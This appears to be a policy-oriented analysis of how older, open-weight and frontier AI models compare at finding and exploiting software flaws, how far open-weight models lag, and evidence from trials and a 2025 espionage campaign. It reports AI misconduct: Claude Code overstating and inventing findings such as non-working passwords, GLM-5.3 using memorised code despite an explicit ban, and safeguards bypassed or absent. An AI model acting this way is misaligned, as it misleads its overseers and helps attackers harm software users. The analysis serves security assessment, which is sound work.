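In *System Over Model, Tested*, an independent researcher, clearbluejar, ran Fort's scanner with two open-weight models on the part of FreeBSD that contains the 17-year-old flaw, about 50 files. At first both models seemed to miss it. Gemma 4 31B left 30 findings. Clearbluejar checked all 30 against the source code and found only one real defect, which was unrelated to the 17-year-old flaw. GPT-OSS-20b left 21 findings and marked the correct one as uncertain.

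Gemma caught the flaw in all 17 further scans of the file, so its first miss had been bad luck. With GPT-OSS-20b, the finding survived review in 11 of 14 further tries. The false alarms persisted, so clearbluejar added a stage in which the same model checks whether an attacker could reach the suspect code. This cut Gemma's 30 findings to 5 and GPT-OSS-20b's 21 to 4. In a separate test, the real flaw passed the new stage all five times. All the runs together cost about $12.

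These figures suggest that small models are useful but unreliable. At Gemma's original rate of 30 findings per 50 files, scanning a 35,000-file kernel would produce about 21,000 findings, whereas Fort's scan with a different model left only hundreds. Noise evidently varies widely with the model and the code, so a small scan is a poor basis for budgeting a large one.

### Agents built on stronger models

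Vidoc Security used two of the models that had failed in Semgrep's test, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but put them in an open-source coding agent. The model first divided the file into sections. A separate agent then examined each section and could consult other files to check its suspicions. Vidoc tried five flaws or groups of flaws from Anthropic's announcement, with three runs per model:

- Both models found the FreeBSD flaw and a flaw in Botan, an encryption library, in every run.
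- Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in every run, and GPT-5.4 never did.
- Neither model reproduced the flaws in FFmpeg, a media program, or wolfSSL, another encryption library. Vidoc rated these runs "partial", meaning that they were informative but did not reach the flaw itself.

Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs, so dividing up the file probably made the difference. This is strong evidence that a model released before Mythos Preview could find even a subtle flaw once a person had chosen the file. But Vidoc, which sells a security product, concludes more broadly that public models can achieve "much the same results". Its tests support that for three of the five cases. Vidoc did not attempt exploits or publish a count of false alarms from the other sections.

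Choosing which files to scan also affects cost. Vidoc paid less than $30 per file, but scanning all 35,000 files in the FreeBSD kernel at close to that price would cost about $1 million. Anthropic saved money by having the model rank the files first, then start with the most promising. So Mythos Preview also had a scaffold that helped it decide where to look, although the model itself did the ranking.

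Niels Provos, a security engineer who had himself added the flawed code to OpenBSD in 1998, came closest to an unaided search. He describes his workflow on the blog of APNIC, which allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region. One agent directs several specialist agents and keeps a written journal, but never reads the source code. The specialists suggest flaws and then try to confirm them by running the code, which removes many false alarms.

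An early version of Provos's workflow, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, identified the OpenBSD flaw but could not demonstrate it. Provos then used Opus 4.6 directly, with some manual steering, to confirm that the flaw could crash a real system. After improving the workflow, he used it to find previously unreported flaws and other significant bugs in four widely used open-source projects. These later findings are stronger evidence because he had no published answer to guide him, as he had with the OpenBSD flaw.

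Opus 4.6 found one of the flaws in a media framework, though Provos had to help with the final demonstration. For another project, he ran the same workflow with Z.ai's open-weight GLM 5.1, which found an 18-year-old flaw in a software library and produced a test that confirmed it. Provos considered Opus 4.7 stronger at judging how serious a flaw is, so he guided it through that analysis. He did not get a working exploit because Opus 4.7 refused to complete one.

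An investigation cost about $150 with Opus 4.6 and $30 with Sonnet 4.6, at roughly 10 million tokens each. GLM 5.1 averaged 27 million tokens over five runs and cost about as much as Sonnet. A smaller model, a distilled Qwen 3.5, could not run the workflow. Small models did better in Fort's scanner because they answer a fixed series of questions about one file, whereas Provos's workflow requires the model to manage a long investigation.

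### Firefox and curl

Tests on current software avoid the problem of known answers. Mythos Preview's best result comes from the web browser Firefox. *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), a post on Bruce Schneier's blog, quotes figures from Mozilla, the browser's maker. Mozilla fixed 22 security flaws in Firefox 148 after a search with Opus 4.6, then fixed 271 in Firefox 150 that an early version of Mythos Preview had found.

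That is more than twelve times as many, even though Opus 4.6 had searched first and could have found the easiest flaws. But the figures don't include the budget or number of runs for each search, and Mozilla may have looked much harder the second time. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* also credits other AI models with part of the wider effort to secure the browser. The comparison suggests that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws, but doesn't show how much better.

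The same doubt applies to a larger rise across the industry. Epoch AI found that 21 organisations published 142% more serious flaws in April 2026 than the 2025 average, and 262% more in May. Anthropic's Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits to use Mythos Preview. Older models might also have produced a surge with so much more money going into searches.

The result from curl suggests the opposite. Curl is a program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Its maintainers had already used several AI tools on it, including AISLE's and OpenAI's Codex Security, which led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in less than a year. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), lead developer Daniel Stenberg writes that someone with access to Mythos Preview scanned the code for him, and the scan reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. His team judged one to be a low-severity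 vulnerability, three to be false alarms and one to be an ordinary bug. The scan also listed about twenty bugs that it did not call vulnerabilities, and almost none of these were false alarms.

Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model had been "primarily marketing", though he acknowledged that earlier tools had had easier bugs to find and that curl was only one project. Another explanation was that hardly any flaws were left, but the following months ruled that out:

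- In June, curl's developers repaired 18 vulnerabilities in one release. According to Paganini (2026), in *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet*, AISLE had found six of them, and researchers using Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had found one each.
- In late August, Stenberg wrote that Mythos and Codex Security had nothing more to report. Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, describes how AISLE then submitted 29 reports, six of which the curl team quickly confirmed as low-severity vulnerabilities.
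- In September, an Anthropic researcher using the company's OSS Scanner reported a high-severity vulnerability, curl's third at that level since 2021. As *curl on OSS-Scanner* recounts, the scanner reported 45 more in November. The maintainers accepted five, all of low severity, and thought most of the others were ordinary bugs.

A strong model's failure to find flaws is thus poor evidence that code is safe. AISLE's success in August also shows that a specialised system can find flaws that a restricted model missed. It is weaker evidence about older models than it seems, because AISLE does not disclose which models it used on curl, and Anthropic does not disclose which model its scanner uses.

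In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort bases AISLE's case on public credits for discoveries. He counts three FreeBSD vulnerabilities each for AISLE and Anthropic. In OpenSSL's April release, he counts five for AISLE and one for Anthropic, which AISLE had also found. Such tallies depend on where each company looked and how many of its findings were public. Fort says he is not claiming that AISLE matches Mythos Preview at building exploits.

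Rankings can also change with the kind of flaw. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* covers a single type of web flaw, in which a site fails to check whether a user is allowed to see a record. Mythos ranked 15th of 17 setups by the share of known flaws it found, below an open-weight model that cost $4.29 per run. But Semgrep scored Mythos by a different method and tested it inside a product that searches for many kinds of flaw at once, so the result is only weak evidence against Mythos.

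The evidence shows that older and open-weight models could already find some of the flaws that made Mythos Preview famous, but they needed a scaffold to divide up the work and needed people to sort the results. Mythos Preview probably found more for the same effort and raised fewer false alarms, and Epoch AI also considers this its likely advantage. The notable case for oversight is GPT-OSS-120b, which had been downloadable since 2025. By April 2026, a cheap scanner enabled it to detect a flaw that Anthropic had used to show why a new model needed restrictions. The public learned this because a security company wanted to make a commercial point.

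### Building exploits from known flaws

The gap is much clearer for exploits. On ExploitBench, where models start from a known flaw, Lee and Brumley ran each model three times on each of the 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine and counted the best result. V8 has a sandbox, a barrier meant to contain an attacker who has gained control of some of its memory. The table shows how many flaws each model exploited to each level:

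| Model | Some memory control inside the sandbox | Access beyond the sandbox | Arbitrary commands | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 35 | 21 | 18 | $204 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 0 | 0 | $30 |
| GLM 5.1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | $6 |

The closed models Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were far behind Mythos Preview, even though they came out after Anthropic announced it. GLM 5.1 found an 18-year-old flaw using Provos's workflow but made almost no progress at exploiting flaws, so skill at finding flaws is a poor guide to skill at exploiting them.

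The test gave every model 300 steps, but the cost of a run varied. One run with Mythos Preview cost as much as four with GPT-5.5 or about 31 with GLM 5.1. More attempts might have raised the weaker models' scores, but longer attempts seem less likely to, because Lee and Brumley found that failed runs stalled at many different points instead of clustering at the step limit.

Help from the scaffold did little to produce complete exploits. With automatic reminders to submit partial work and keep going, GPT-5.5 gained some memory control on 22 flaws instead of 13, but it still never ran arbitrary commands. With the same reminders, Gemini's count fell from 16 to 8, partly because more of its runs ended in technical errors. GPT-5.5 produced its only complete exploit when run in OpenAI's own command-line tool, compared with 18 for Mythos Preview.

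Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion from about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploits. It combined them into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The two looked equal in some early comparisons because those used a weaker, earlier version of Mythos Preview or tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

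Even companies that disagree about finding flaws mostly agree about exploiting them. Semgrep's *Mythos* calls exploits the model's biggest advance, and Vidoc Security thinks any remaining gap over public models is more likely to be in exploits than in basic discovery. Fort suspects that open models would narrow the gap if they had tools and could test their work. ExploitBench gave them both, but in spring 2026 they still fell far short on V8. Open-weight models have improved since then.

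This evidence suggests that the models available before Mythos Preview could not exploit hardened software as well as it can. But V8 is an unusually difficult target, and weaker models may do better against ordinary programs. No one has published a test of those older models in a scaffold designed as carefully for developing exploits as AISLE's was for finding flaws.

### A fair comparison

A better test would give Mythos Preview and several older models the same codebase and budget, with no hints about where to look. The code should be current, so that nobody knows the answers in advance. Each model would run several times in a common scaffold and several times in the best scaffold available for it, since clearbluejar's first runs were misleading. The project's maintainers would judge the findings without knowing which model produced them.

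The score should include the cost of checking false alarms. If a search costs B, produces n findings that take h dollars each to check, and yields k real flaws, the cost per real flaw is

(B + h × n) ÷ k

A model that is 100 times cheaper to run can still cost more per real flaw if it reports many more false findings. Suppose, as an invented example, that checking costs $50 per finding. A model that costs $100 to run and reports 300 findings, five of them real, costs $3,020 per real flaw. One that costs $10,000 to run and reports 20 findings, five of them real, costs $2,200 per real flaw.

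A second stage would pool the confirmed flaws and ask every model to exploit them in an isolated copy of the software. This would show which older models can find flaws but not exploit them, and which can do both. Anthropic or a government institute with access to Mythos Preview would have to run the test. Whichever runs it should also pay the people who check the findings, because maintainers such as curl's already have more AI-assisted reports than they can comfortably handle.

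## How soon open-weight models reach frontier cyber skills

In spring 2026, the open-weight GLM 5.1 made almost no progress on ExploitBench. By late September, Anthropic was warning that GLM-5.3, a later model from the same Chinese company, Z.ai, could build complete exploits on its own, as Claude Mythos Preview could. If downloadable models usually catch up with restricted ones this quickly, testing frontier models gives only a few months' notice. Public evidence puts the lag in hacking skills at about three to about eight months. The range is wide partly because some skills spread faster than others and partly because people measure the lag differently.

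### How people measure the lag

The usual method is to score an open-weight model o on a set of tasks and find the earliest closed model c that did at least as well. With t for release date and S for score, the lag is

L = t(o) − min { t(c) : S(c) ≥ S(o) }

How far open-weight models appear to lag depends heavily on the tasks tested. CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 includes two software engineering tests. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of repairs to well-known programs, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3%, about 6 points below GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another language, it scored 41.7%, about 36 points below GPT-5.5. A public test can make the lag look shorter if models saw the test during training or if the best models are close to its maximum score. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it significantly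 weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on one of CAISI's own tests.

Scores also depend on the scaffold. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 averaged 5.51 out of 16 points (34%) on ExploitBench when the scaffold gave it occasional reminders, and 4.30 (27%) in Codex without reminders. On CAISI's own version of the test, with automatic reminders, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%. An open-weight model that scored 35% would have caught up with GPT-5.5 by The Decoder's figures but not by CAISI's.

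The measured lag also depends on which dates are used. Mythos Preview went only to selected partners in April 2026, so analysts must decide whether to count from a restricted release. The end date can be unclear too, because a developer may launch a model through its own service before publishing the weights. Some analysts also quote a running lag, which is how far behind the best open-weight model is today. Unlike the lag between two releases, which is fixed, this figure grows every day until someone releases a better open-weight model.

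CAISI combines several tests on a single scale to avoid depending on one. Each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so if one model has even odds on a task, a model 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1, or a 91% chance. Analysts can convert a gap in points into months by looking up when closed models had the same score. On Epoch AI's index of general ability, the best open-weight models have trailed by an average of 8 points and four months since January 2026, which implies the closed frontier gained about 2 points a month.

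A sudden jump in frontier ability immediately widens the gap, but estimates of the lag in months are still based on how long open models took to match an earlier, weaker frontier. Nobody can measure how long open models will take to match the new frontier until one does.

### Four to seven months

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, gives the most detailed public estimate. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two open-weight models that were contenders for the lead when they came out, on two kinds of task.

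Its 70 narrow tasks each test a particular skill, such as exploiting a web application or working out what a compiled program does. Eighteen suit a technical person with little security experience, and eight typically need a specialist with at least ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Each model also had ten runs on the cyber range, "The Last Ones", with up to 100 million tokens per run.

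| Open-weight model | 70 narrow tasks | "The Last Ones" |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, from 4 months earlier | Level with Opus 4.5, from just under 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Level with Opus 4.5, from 5 months earlier | Below Sonnet 4.5, from 7 months earlier |

AISI bases its headline estimate of a 4 to 7 month gap on GLM-5.2. It had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The gap seems to have narrowed, but the ranges overlap, and a couple of strong releases could account for the change.

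The result on narrow tasks looks solid. GLM-5.2 matched the same closed models at all four levels of difficulty, and the comparisons held when AISI raised the budget to 50 million tokens and used its full set of 96 tasks.

AISI considers the range weaker evidence because it has few ranges and many narrow tasks. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. If it lost track of the plan, a scaffold that stores the plan for the model might remove some of the lag without changing the weights.

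AISI did not look for the settings or scaffold that worked best for each open-weight model, and says its results probably understate these models' abilities slightly. The true lag may therefore be shorter than 4 to 7 months. The gains Kang and colleagues got from longer runs give this some support. But the same effort might also have raised the closed models' scores, and the lag would be shorter only if the open-weight models gained more.

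CAISI also placed GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6, using different tests: ExploitBench, CTF-Archive (a set of 285 difficult capture-the-flag problems) and some earlier benchmarks. GLM-5.2 was still well behind the best closed models of the day. It solved 39.3% of the CTF-Archive problems, while Opus 4.8 solved 48.4%, Mythos Preview 65.6% and GPT-5.5 70.5%.

Both institutes compared GLM-5.2 with closed models from February or earlier. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking skill that AISI had recorded. AISI warned that its estimate did not predict when open-weight models would match those two models.

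### Kimi K3 completes the range once

Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, launched Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. UK AISI and CAISI tested the model together and published their findings on July 23 in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

On the cyber range The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Mythos Preview had done so in April, so the lag was about three months if measured by whether a model can complete the range at all. The two best closed models completed it more often, in 6 and 7 of ten attempts. Kimi K3's single success in ten is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate anywhere from 0.3% to 45%.

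The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks without human help if someone told it to and gave it access. However, the test range contained a route that its builders had deliberately put there.

Kimi K3 was much further behind at building exploits. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, but it ran arbitrary commands on none of the 41 flaws. The most capable models managed that on 20 of the 41 on average. UK AISI and CAISI gave no lag in months, and their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking skill is less certain than those for other models because it rests on ExploitBench alone. (The 24% for GLM-5.2 is itself slightly higher than the 21.4% in CAISI's report two weeks earlier, a reminder that small differences on this test mean little.)

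In July 2026, an open-weight model could sometimes complete a simple intrusion but could not take full control of a hardened program. The ability to do the latter was one of the main reasons Anthropic had given for restricting Mythos Preview.

### GLM-5.3 and what further training can do

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 59 days after releasing GLM-5.2, and published the weights about two weeks later. In its launch post, quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai attributes every gain to post-training. The base model, the product of the first and largest training run, was unchanged. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had the model practise security tasks in controlled environments. This training changed the weights, so GLM-5.3 is a new model rather than a fixed model with a better scaffold.

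GLM-5.3 was much better than GLM-5.2 at exploiting flaws. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, where CAISI had measured GLM-5.2 at between 21% and 24%. Those figures come from different testers, but Japan's AI Safety Institute also tested GLM-5.3 and found it more than twice as capable of developing exploits as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

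CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 8. Little more than five weeks later, a developer had roughly doubled the same base model's skill at exploiting flaws. The developer had practice environments, staff and a great deal of computing, and few others could do the same. In the experiment by Wei and colleagues, an attacker with $36 of computing gained nothing from fine-tuning in a single attempt. No public experiment shows how far an attacker between those extremes, such as a criminal group or small state with millions of dollars, could get with a copy of GLM-5.2.

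By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 matches Anthropic's Mythos 5 on one test and is well behind on others. Baptista and Chen report CyberGym scores of 84.5% for GLM-5.3 and 83.8% for Mythos 5, but the strongest models had nearly saturated that test by June, so the similar scores reveal little about how the two compare. noze adds that when CyberGym's creators used agents to look for unknown flaws, 759 crashes led to only nine confirmed flaws.

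Mythos 5 scored 78.0% on ExploitBench, and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%. In a timed test of building attacks, GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while Mythos 5 completed 181 and 247. The extra four hours raised GLM-5.3's total by 24% and Mythos 5's by 36%. Stronger models also made better use of long runs in AISI's tests.

Mythos 5 dates from June, but Mythos Preview is the better reference for the lag because it was the first model that Anthropic restricted. CAISI measured Mythos Preview at 57.2% on ExploitBench, barely above the score Z.ai reported for GLM-5.3. Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that GLM-5.3 has strong abilities to build complete exploits without human help. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that, in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts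 and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be chance. On this evidence, a publicly downloadable model roughly matched Mythos Preview's ability to build exploits just under five months after Mythos Preview's restricted launch.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells closed models, so it gains if customers and governments come to see open-weight models as dangerous. Its exploit counts still deserve some trust, because Z.ai's own score points to the same level of skill and Z.ai had no reason to help Anthropic make its case. CAISI, which doesn't sell models, also described GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model in its September 17 assessment, quoted by Fasano and colleagues. Anthropic's commercial interest is a better reason for caution about how it interprets the risk than for doubting its counts. The researchers acknowledge that defenders can benefit from the same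 model.

Irregular's tests suggest a longer lag for whole attacks. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the company tested GLM-5.3 on 13 scenarios based on real incidents. The model had to choose a route, coordinate steps that depended on each other and recover from failures. It refused none of the scenarios and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. It still trailed the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Irregular had seen closed models begin to make similar progress with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, which would put the lag at about eight months.

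The same tests raised a doubt about scores for finding flaws, because a test with planted flaws in well-known programs can overstate how well any model would do on code it has never seen. Irregular had planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to identify them. In about 80% of the successful runs that the company examined, the model had used its memory of the original code, which helps because any difference from the original is suspicious. The model repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when Irregular explicitly forbade it. Closed models also use remembered code, so this shortens the measured lag only if open-weight models rely on it more.

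### Six to seven months, counted from when

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) found that GLM-5.3 ranked first among open-weight models on Epoch AI's index of hacking skill, and that closed models had reached the same level 6 to 7 months earlier.

The choice of starting date makes a large difference. Counting back from GLM-5.3's launch in August leads to January or February, the time of Opus 4.6. CAISI and AISI's narrow tasks had already placed GLM-5.2 at that level, so this would imply that the extra training had achieved very little. Counting back from October leads to March or April, close to the arrival of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief*, compare today's best open-weight model with the top closed models "from 6-7 months ago", which favours October. If that is right, Epoch AI's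 estimate is a running lag, and the lag between releases was nearer four or five months. Epoch AI's estimate would then agree with AISI's estimate and Anthropic's counts, despite its higher headline number.

Open-weight models do not clearly catch up with closed ones faster or slower in hacking than in other skills. On Epoch AI's indexes, open-weight models were further behind in hacking than in general ability, where the average lag was four months. CAISI found the opposite for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which was four months behind closed models in hacking and six months behind overall. Training specifically for security, as Z.ai did, can evidently shorten the lag in hacking without shortening the overall lag.

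Newer open-weight models have since been released. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026) calculated that on December 3 Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. He compared general ability, so these figures don't measure the lag in hacking skills. However, Moonshot AI's early benchmark results suggested that Kimi K3.1 Pro might also be stronger than GLM-5.3 at security work.

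### An attack on current software

Benchmark scores don't show whether a model can harm people who keep their software up to date. Epoch AI tested this with GLM-5.3 and Firefox. Mozilla publishes the code for a security fix before the fixed browser reaches users, a delay called the patch gap. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 compromised all six versions of Firefox released between September 17 and October 26, using only information that was public when each version came out.

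In every case, the result was a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking or downloading anything. Epoch AI gave the model up to 48 hours per version, and its fastest success took 12 hours. None of the services hosting the model refused or intervened.

Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, but Epoch AI spent over $100,000 on Firefox in total, mostly on building a realistic test environment and on preliminary trials. That is at least $17,000 for each of six versions. An attacker who reused the same preparation for a year of weekly releases would pay roughly $2,900 per release ($100,000 ÷ 52 + $1,000), if the preparation stayed useful.

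The attacks on the most recent versions also depended on a separate, unpublished flaw. Epoch AI reported it, and Mozilla fixed it in the October 27 release, which should make later attacks harder.

Similar attempts on Google Chrome failed, although Epoch AI spent around $100,000 on those too. Ament and colleagues caution that this is not strong evidence of Chrome's safety, because better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. The failure still suggests caution in interpreting GLM-5.3's 54.4% on ExploitBench, which uses Chrome's own engine. The benchmark supplies the flaw and its fix, and reaching some stages of an exploit against one component is much easier than defeating the whole current browser.

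The Firefox result is the most worrying evidence about open-weight models in this period, because the target was current software with some 200 million users and the model worked alone once the environment was ready. But the research group had money and expertise, and the model could use published fixes to locate the flaws. An attacker who had to find a flaw without a published fix would face a harder task.

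### What a run costs

An open-weight model can be months behind a closed one and still be the cheaper way to do a job that both can manage. AISI compared prices for its own tests:

| | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One range run of 100 million tokens | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: about $46; DeepSeek V4-Pro: $1.19 |
| One narrow task that both models always solved | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
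| One narrow task that both models always solved | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 |

These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models elsewhere, so its actual costs may have differed. Someone who owns suitable hardware pays only for its upkeep and electricity.

GLM-5.2's range run cost an average of $0.46 per million tokens, well below the list prices of $1.40 for input and $4.40 for output given in *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. This is probably because an agent resends much of the same record to the model at every step, and Z.ai charges only $0.26 per million tokens for text its servers have already processed. Long runs therefore cost less than they would at list prices.

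On narrow tasks it could complete, DeepSeek V4-Pro was about 45 times cheaper than a closed model that was no more reliable. On the range, one Opus 4.6 run cost as much as about 71 DeepSeek V4-Pro runs. Those runs would help an attacker only if a few got much further than average, because the model typically stopped earlier than Sonnet 4.5. A low price makes up for a lag in skill on short tasks that an attacker can repeat, but helps much less with long intrusions.

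### What a few months allow

The events of 2026 are fairly encouraging for people who would concentrate oversight on frontier models. Anthropic identified a dangerous ability in April, and a downloadable model came close to matching it at the end of August. Meanwhile, according to Fasano and colleagues, Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Frontier testing gave defenders a correct warning, and they used it. But five months is a short time to repair that many flaws and install the repairs on people's machines, and the Firefox experiment suggests that publishing a repair can help attackers.

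The open-weight model that eventually matches a closed frontier model also has weaker safeguards. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but never refused to develop an exploit when working as an agent. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused no offensive hacking tasks in tests by the non-profit SaferAI. Anthropic's researchers got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, using simple methods that failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. A malicious user can therefore do more with an open-weight model than with a closed model that has the same benchmark score, because the closed model would block some of the work.

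Early assessments of GLM-5.2 were a poor guide to what followed, which supports the whole-system view. Within months, further training had doubled the same base model's skill at exploiting flaws, and Epoch AI's costly preparation had made the new version capable of attacking a current browser. A safety buffer based on the July results would have had to be very wide to allow for both. However, much of this gain came with a new release, so a rule requiring tests at launch would have triggered a new one.

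People who put defence first care less about the lag than about how capable open-weight models already are. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task holds back most cybercriminals, but that an agent they can run privately could help them with many tasks at once. A model doesn't need to match the frontier to help in this way. A shorter lag does strengthen the case for spending on defence now, because an organisation that takes a year to replace a vulnerable system can't wait for frontier test results before it starts.

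Government institutes in three countries examined at least one of the newest open-weight models in 2026, and they used GLM-5.2 again for comparison after its successors appeared. The timing of their reports limits what the institutes can do about a release. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 came out 22 days after the model's weights, and its assessment of GLM-5.3 came out about three weeks after that model's weights. Only the joint report on Kimi K3 appeared before the developer's planned date for publishing the weights, four days ahead of it.

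## What trials with people and real attacks show

Benchmarks measure what a model can do for a skilled tester, not how much it would help an ordinary person or whether real attackers use it. Trials with volunteers and investigations of actual break-ins provide some evidence on both. By late 2026, this evidence showed that attackers were doing serious damage with models anyone could buy or download. None of the cases below clearly involves an old model that became dangerous in a new scaffold, but investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used.

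### Chatbots in 2025 and an agent in 2026

AISI commissioned RAND, a research institute, to find out how much chatbots help people who are not expert hackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting randomised trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. The 157 participants included novices and people with technical backgrounds. Half could use leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other half worked without AI. Both groups attempted three attack chains, each a series of questions that led through a complete attack.

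Access to AI generally made no statistically significant difference to how many people completed a chain. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among technical participants.

The trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit. Even if all 157 people had attempted the same chain, comparing the two halves would give a margin of error of up to about 16 points, and comparing only the novices would give a wider one. The 18-point gain could be chance or a real and fairly large effect.

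Novices gained most from AI on the first questions in a chain. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave them some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue, rather than helping equally with every step. Refusals slowed people down. Half of the participants who had AI got at least one refusal, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups.

The follow-up study had a very different result. In spring 2026, RAND gave the same challenges to Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, both on general sale. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, while the people in the first trial had been given eight hours. The researchers' instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and they stepped in only when a process hung.

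RAND concludes that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. That inference is reasonable, but the researchers ran the agent themselves, and a novice might get stuck in ways they did not. One model also used progress that another model had left on the target, which saved time and money.

Three things changed between the two studies. The models were newer, an agent scaffold replaced the chat window, and the software carried out the steps that a person had carried out before. RAND has results for only two of the four combinations of model and scaffold:

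| | Chat window, with a person doing the work | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 models | Almost nobody finished the harder chains | No result |
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | No result | Solved every challenge |

Other evidence suggests both changes mattered. On Cybench, Opus 4.1, one of the models in the trial, solved a good share of the tasks in a plain agent loop, without a person typing the commands. The newer Sonnet 4.5 did much better in the same loop.

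Running Opus 4.1 in Claude Code on RAND's challenges would fill the most important gap in this evidence, probably for a few tens of dollars. If it solved the harder chains, then a model sold in 2025 already had the ability, and a trial with chatbots missed it. If it failed, the success would be mostly due to the newer models, and this example would support concentrating on the frontier.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

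By the time RAND's trial began, some attackers were using AI tools that do more than chat. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into other organisations' networks, and it believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and confirms a handful of successful intrusions. The attackers had misled the model about the purpose of the work. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them.

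Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved important steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to a break-in. In one example, the model spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving.

That percentage may be a poor measure of how much the model helped the attackers. Anthropic derived it from the speed, volume and pattern of requests, which show that software did most of the activity but not how much of it was useful. A few minutes spent choosing a target may matter more than hours of scanning. The model also often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its claims. Nobody knows how many of the 30 targets the same group would have breached without AI.

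Anthropic has mixed incentives. The episode embarrassed the company, but its report also recommends that defenders use AI, which Anthropic sells. Its account is still the best available evidence of what happened on its service, since no one else had the logs.

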